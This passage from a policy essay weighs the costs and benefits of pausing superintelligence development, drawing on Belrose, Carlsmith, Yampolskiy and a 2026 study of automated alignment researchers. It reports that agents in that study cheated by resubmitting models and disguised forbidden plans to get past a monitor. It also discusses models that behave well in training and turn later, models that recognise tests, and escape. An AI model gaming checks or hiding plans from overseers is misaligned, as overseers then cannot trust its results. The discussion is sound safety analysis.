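Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold more power than any government in history. They also point out that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of some nuclear research, and is still a democracy. Their first argument depends on someone being able to control a superintelligence, which MIRI itself considers unlikely with present methods. If nobody could, the alternative to a powerful inspectorate would be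 extinction, which would make the case for the inspectorate even stronger.

Their reply is less reassuring for existing dictatorships, where a treaty could give the police a respectable reason to watch scientists. A well-designed treaty could limit the harm. Baker and colleagues would limit inspections to large computing projects. They also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action that uses the monitoring equipment, so that no single government could switch off its rivals' chips.

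### What people would lose

ITIF (2026), a think tank for science and technology policy, objects that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families, so banning it would be "a profound mistake". Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would sacrifice some benefits and hurt industry and financial markets. Existing models and specialised systems would still be available, but a cure that only a superintelligence could find would have to wait.

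A rough calculation shows how the case for a ban depends on its length and on how many deaths a safe superintelligence could prevent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that superintelligence would kill all eight billion people, the figure Scher and colleagues use to argue that even a fairly small risk is unacceptable. A ban that allowed people to remove this risk would save 800 million lives on average. If a safe superintelligence could prevent a third of the world's 60 million or so yearly deaths, each year of delay would mean 20 million preventable deaths, and the ban would save more lives than were lost to the delay if it lasted less than 40 years. If a safe superintelligence could prevent every death, the limit would be about 13 years.

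At a 1% risk, these limits would fall to four years and sixteen months. Someone who thinks the danger is small and the benefits are huge can therefore reasonably oppose a decades-long ban, while someone who shares MIRI's expectations should support it. The calculation leaves out everyone who would be born later, and including them would make the case for a ban much stronger. It also assumes that people would use the delay to make superintelligence safer.

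## What the time gained by regulation could be used for

Regulation might indirectly lead to a method of controlling superintelligence by giving researchers time to find one. For this to happen, regulation must delay dangerous systems long enough to matter, researchers must make progress during the delay, and that progress must produce a method that works. If each step had a 50% chance of success once the earlier steps had succeeded, the plan would have a one in eight chance of working.

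### How much delay ordinary rules cause

The money developers spend on complying with regulation would probably do little to slow AI down. Yampolskiy expects any red tape to slow it, because money that goes to lawyers can't buy computing power. But suppose new safety laws cost the leading developers $100 million a year in legal fees, audits and paperwork. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, much of it in AI data centres. The compliance bill would be about 0.014% of that. If progress slowed in proportion, a year's work would take a little over an hour longer. A bill a hundred times as large would add about five days.

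Making computing power more expensive might do more. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competing developers who divide their spending between safety and performance. When the competitors are alike, a higher price for computing makes them safer if and only if performance scales faster than safety. Yampolskiy's view that money buys capability more easily than safety suggests that it does. But a fixed legal bill doesn't change the price of additional chips, so the model supports a tax on computing power better than it supports paperwork requirements.

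Rules can cause much more delay by making developers wait. Suppose a developer needs 120 days to build each new model with the help of the last one, and a law requires a 60-day review before the developer may use each new model. Progress that would have taken two years would then take three. The real delay would probably be shorter, because the developer could prepare its next model during the review.

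A law could also concentrate the delay on the least safe models. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* describes enforced safety checks that slow down companies that fail them, which gives researchers time to work on the unsolved problems. A company whose model passed would lose little time, but one that could not fix its model would have to wait until somebody worked out how.

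The year or two that Dario Amodei asked for in September is far longer than reporting laws are likely to delay AI progress. Anthropic estimated in June that the length of task AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a one-year delay would hold back three doublings and a two-year delay would hold back six. If a system can complete a 16-hour task today, systems would reach 128-hour tasks in a year and 1,024-hour tasks, about half a working year, in two.

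### Whether more time brings more safety

Carlsmith's basic argument for delay, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, is that safety research takes time, even if AI systems do most of it. If developers don't have enough time at each stage to make the next stage's systems safe, they will fail. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, complains that some opponents of restraint admit that people might need more time to survive, yet have no plan for that case.

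How valuable a delay is depends partly on whether extra researchers could achieve the same thing. *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* offers a rough model. Twice as much time produces twice as much progress, but twice as many trained experts produce only about 1.4 times as much, because some work takes time however many people do it. Since 1.4 is roughly the square root of 2, the model amounts to:

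progress = *T* × √*N* × *p*

Here *T* is the time available, *N* is the number of trained experts, and *p* is their productivity, which depends on how capable AI systems are at the time.

| Change | Effect on progress |
|---|---|
| Twice the time | 2 times |
| Twice the experts | about 1.4 times |
| Twice the time and twice the experts | about 2.8 times |
| Eight times the experts | about 2.8 times |

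A long delay might double both the time available and the number of experts, since newcomers could train in the meantime. To match this without a delay, the field would need eight times as many experts.

The post points out that the experts might be easier to get than the extra time, which weakens this argument for regulation. It put spending on AI safety at no more than $0.2 billion a year, so an eightfold increase would bring it to at most $1.6 billion. Doubling the time available might mean holding the companies back by ten years, which the post guessed would cost them $5 trillion. They would fight such a delay much harder than a research grant. The post put investment by four big technology companies at $235 billion a year, and the 2026 figure is about three times as high, so they now have even more to lose.

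Some of the model's assumptions favor delay. Doubling the time doubles the progress only because the post defines progress that way, and the 1.4 figure is a guess. The experts must already know what they are doing, so money alone cannot provide them quickly. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 620 full-time equivalents working on technical AI safety. Eight times that is nearly 5,000, and training them would take years.

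The right figure probably differs between kinds of research. *A note about differential technological development* argues that many people can work in parallel on observing how current systems behave, while theoretical work has to proceed in sequence because each idea depends on earlier ones. In the worst case, the field might have to wait for a new generation of researchers with better concepts. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* similarly argues that a society cannot advance its technology arbitrarily fast just by having more researchers work in parallel. If alignment mostly needs new theory, a delay is more valuable than the model suggests, and extra money is less valuable.

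Alignment research also saves people only if it is finished in time. Suppose it needs between one and a hundred years of work, and is as likely to need one to two years as two to four, or four to eight. If superintelligence is two years away, researchers have a 15% chance of finishing, and two more years raise it to 30%. If superintelligence is ten years away, they already have a 50% chance, and two more years raise it only to 54%. On these assumptions, a short delay helps most when superintelligence is close. If control is impossible, a delay never raises the chance of success.

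### AI systems as alignment researchers

The last term in the formula, *p*, could change more than the other two. A field of 620 people might do the work of many thousands if AI systems could do alignment research.

In August 2026 researchers at Anthropic and UC Berkeley published the best evidence so far that AI systems can do some of it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults of language models, such as lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's mistakes and obeying harmful requests in disguise. For each fault, the experiment went roughly as follows:

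1. Four agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Five others each proposed a way of training the fault out of a small language model, and wrote it up before seeing any results.
3. A monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied answers from a stronger model.
4. The agents trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it on three to five tests.
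5. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

A method's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If a model told the truth 60% of the time and training raised this to 80%, the method scored 50%. Chen and colleagues combined the tests so that a method that failed to improve the model on even one of them scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

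For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on another test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving them up to eight hours each. Their proposals covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on every one, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts and so was partly due to luck.

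Another part of the study is closer to the problem of superintelligence, because a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The early version's alignment score rose to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But the two models were almost equally capable, and the score covers only the ten faults the training data was meant to fix.

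A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. A few agents disguised a forbidden plan to try to get it past the reviewer. None of this affected the methods that the study reported, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A more capable agent that wanted to deceive them might be caught less often.

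The main limit is that every fault in the study came with a way to measure it. Nobody has a test for whether a superintelligence would stay under control, so agents would have no score to improve. Some faults may not appear until models are stronger, and others may appear only over days of work, so each experiment on them would be slow. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. If so, automated research makes a delay more useful, because the harder alignment work would need the extra time.

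*Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests a way past this limit. AI systems could do much of the non-conceptual alignment research, which could then help people safely automate the conceptual research. The paper says there is "a real shot" at this, though failure is also plausible.

How much research people should do themselves during a delay depends on how their work combines with that of AI systems. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts two possibilities. In the additive model, total research is the sum of what people and AI systems do. If 600 people worked alongside AI systems that did as much research as 9,400 people, training another 600 people would increase the total by only 6%. In the multiplicative model, people direct the AI systems, so doubling the number of good supervisors could up to double the amount of research. Chen and colleagues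 found that giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results, which fits the additive model. But people had chosen the faults and the tests, and making those choices may be most of the research needed for superintelligence.

A pause could hinder this research by withholding the capable models it may need. If governments had stopped AI development in early 2023, nobody would have had Opus 4.8 to run the experiment. If a pause began now, researchers would still have today's models, which can evidently do useful work, but they would have no stronger models to study or to help with the research. Carlsmith thinks a good system of restraint has to leave room for the alignment research it is meant to give time for, which is part of why such a system is hard to design. An exception that let researchers train stronger models for study could bring back the danger that the pause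 was meant to prevent.

### Whether a pause would backfire

Some critics think a pause would increase the risk. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that researchers learn to align AI by watching it go wrong and correcting it. A pause would limit them to models no stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, and she thought developers could already align those pretty well.

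She saw the years before GPT-3 came out in 2020 as a kind of natural pause. Alignment researchers had nothing like a general AI to experiment on, so they worked mostly on theory, which she thinks did little good. Later events partly support her. Researchers have since found models that recognise tests and agents that attack other companies' computers, and they could hardly have studied either in GPT-4. But they haven't solved these problems, and newer models arrive before they can. Her argument is stronger against the pause people proposed in 2023 than against one that would start with today's models, which have plenty of faults left to study.

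AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a related objection, that safety work may be most useful just before somebody builds the risky system. On this view, developers should get as close to dangerous AI as they can, stop, and do the safety work there. This makes sense if they can tell where to stop. Since tests cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a developer might find out that it had gone too far only after the model had escaped.

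#### A sudden jump afterwards

Belrose's second worry is that computer chips would keep improving during a pause. When the pause ended, developers could use all the accumulated computing power at once, a situation called a *hardware overhang*. AI might then improve so suddenly that nobody had time to correct its mistakes. She assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, so a dollar would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty.

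By the same rule, better chips would add a factor of only about 1.7 during a two-year pause. Better training methods could add much more. If researchers cut the computation needed for a given model to a third each year, after two years it would need only a ninth as much. Together with better chips, the gain would be a factor of about 16, as much as Belrose expected from ten years of better chips alone. A short pause therefore needs limits on research into training methods more than limits on chips, and a long one needs both.

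Governments could also end a pause gradually. If they doubled the permitted amount of computation every six months, developers would need about two years to use up a sixteenfold overhang, and researchers could study each new generation of models. Belrose replies that even then AI would improve faster than it would have without the pause, and that governments are unlikely to follow a careful schedule. The second objection is more worrying because governments would face strong pressure to let companies catch up quickly.

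#### The loss of a lead

Another objection to a pause, described in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, is that the companies most concerned about safety are the most likely to obey it, so weak enforcement would hurt them and help their careless rivals.

Within one country, a binding rule with inspectors answers this objection. Between countries, a pause by one side can safely last only as long as its lead. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". A developer that is six months ahead can spend six months on safety and still be level with its rival, but if alignment takes five years, the developer will have to either race again or fall behind.

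Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, rejects the idea that countries become safer by dropping safety rules to get ahead. He accepts that AI raises real questions of national security but thinks they call for stronger regulation. His argument is persuasive for a superintelligence that nobody can control, but less so for weaker systems that an army can control, because a country that fell behind in developing them could lose a war.

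The size of the slowdown also matters. In a discussion on the blog Strange Loop Canon, someone had used an informal simulation to compare futures with and without regulation. A critic asked whether it counted a future in which rules slow America by 1–2% as just as bad as one in which unregulated AI kills everyone. A 2% slowdown is about a week a year, which is a small sacrifice for any rule that noticeably reduces the chance of extinction, but a ten-year pause would be a large one.

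#### Research that moves elsewhere

Belrose also expected research to move to countries without a pause. The researchers least worried about safety would be the most willing to move, or they could work remotely for foreign companies. Illegal laboratories in the pausing countries could rent computing power abroad. She thought progress elsewhere would eventually force the pausing countries to end the pause, whether or not their researchers had finished.

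This is a serious problem for a pause in one country. A pause that covered every country with enough chips would largely avoid it, but Belrose thought such an agreement very unlikely, and she feared that a government strong enough to enforce one could become a permanent tyranny. In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, one reader defended a temporary pause as a stop-gap until there were stronger international rules. Belrose replied that calling it a stop-gap would not bring those rules about, and that people should also consider what would happen if they never came.

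#### How hard alignment is

Much of the disagreement comes from Belrose's optimism about alignment. Researchers can read and change every number inside an AI system, which nobody can do with a human brain. She argued that training would therefore almost surely weaken any secret plan to kill people, because the plan would not help the system earn good ratings. But training changes only what affects the ratings. Commenters objected that training also rewards planning ahead, and that a very capable planner might behave well throughout training and then turn on people when circumstances changed. The agents that cheated in Anthropic's study are a mild warning that models can learn to hide things from the people who check them.

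Belrose also put the burden of proof on those who want a pause, because governments don't pause most new technologies. A reader of the version published as *AI pause will likely backfire (guest post)* replied that most technologies have almost no chance of causing a catastrophe. If alignment is as easy as Belrose thought, a pause has large drawbacks and few benefits. If Evan Hubinger is right that nobody has a plan to align a superintelligence, her objections are still good reasons to design a pause carefully, but they only weakly support going ahead without one.

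### When a pause should end

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training models more powerful than GPT-4. On the Lex Fridman Podcast the following year, Yampolskiy said the condition for ending a pause should be "not time, but capabilities".

A pause with a fixed end date is easier to agree on, because everybody knows what they are giving up. But a two-year pause ends after two years even if alignment needs ten more years. It also gives companies little reason to work on safety, since they can build data centres and wait for it to end.

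Biologists tried a conditional pause in 1974. They had learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that the results might spread disease. A group of leading scientists asked colleagues to put off certain experiments until the hazards were better understood or there were ways to contain them. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists agreed to replace the pause with safety rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. Part of the solution was new technology. A team led by Roy Curtiss in Alabama bred a strain of bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory.

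The biologists had an easier job than alignment researchers do. Curtiss could test whether his bacteria died, while nobody knows how to test whether a superintelligence would obey. The biologists also did not yet have an industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars waiting for the pause to end.

A law for AI would therefore need to spell out what counts as control. Yampolskiy listed some of the abilities he would want to see:

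- explaining how the system works;
- predicting both its final goal and the steps it will take to get there;
- controlling it, whether directly or in some other way;
- verifying that it does what its makers intended;
- giving it instructions without ambiguity.

The law would also have to settle how well developers must do each of these. Yampolskiy thinks people can get useful explanations of a large model but never a complete one, because it has too many connections for anyone to comprehend. If he is right, a law that demanded complete explanations would permanently ban such models, even if developers found another reliable way to control them. But if the law accepted any useful explanation, it might let through a model that had hidden the important part.

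Research during the pause carries its own risk. Yampolskiy warns that a system people can explain well can also improve itself more easily, since readable code would be easier for it to rewrite than billions of obscure numbers. Officials might therefore have to restrict some safety research too, or at least limit who sees the results.

Timed and conditional pauses differ most when the evidence is unclear. A two-year pause ends on schedule even if only half the experts think a new method works. A conditional pause continues until the developer persuades the rest, and it never ends if control is impossible.

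But people living under such a pause could not easily tell whether researchers were one year from a solution or looking for something that doesn't exist. After twenty years, patients waiting for new treatments and companies with plans on hold would press legislators to relax the condition. The law could require an independent body to report each year on which of the listed abilities developers had demonstrated, and how capable the systems used in those demonstrations were. Legislators could then see whether the research was making progress before deciding whether to change the terms.
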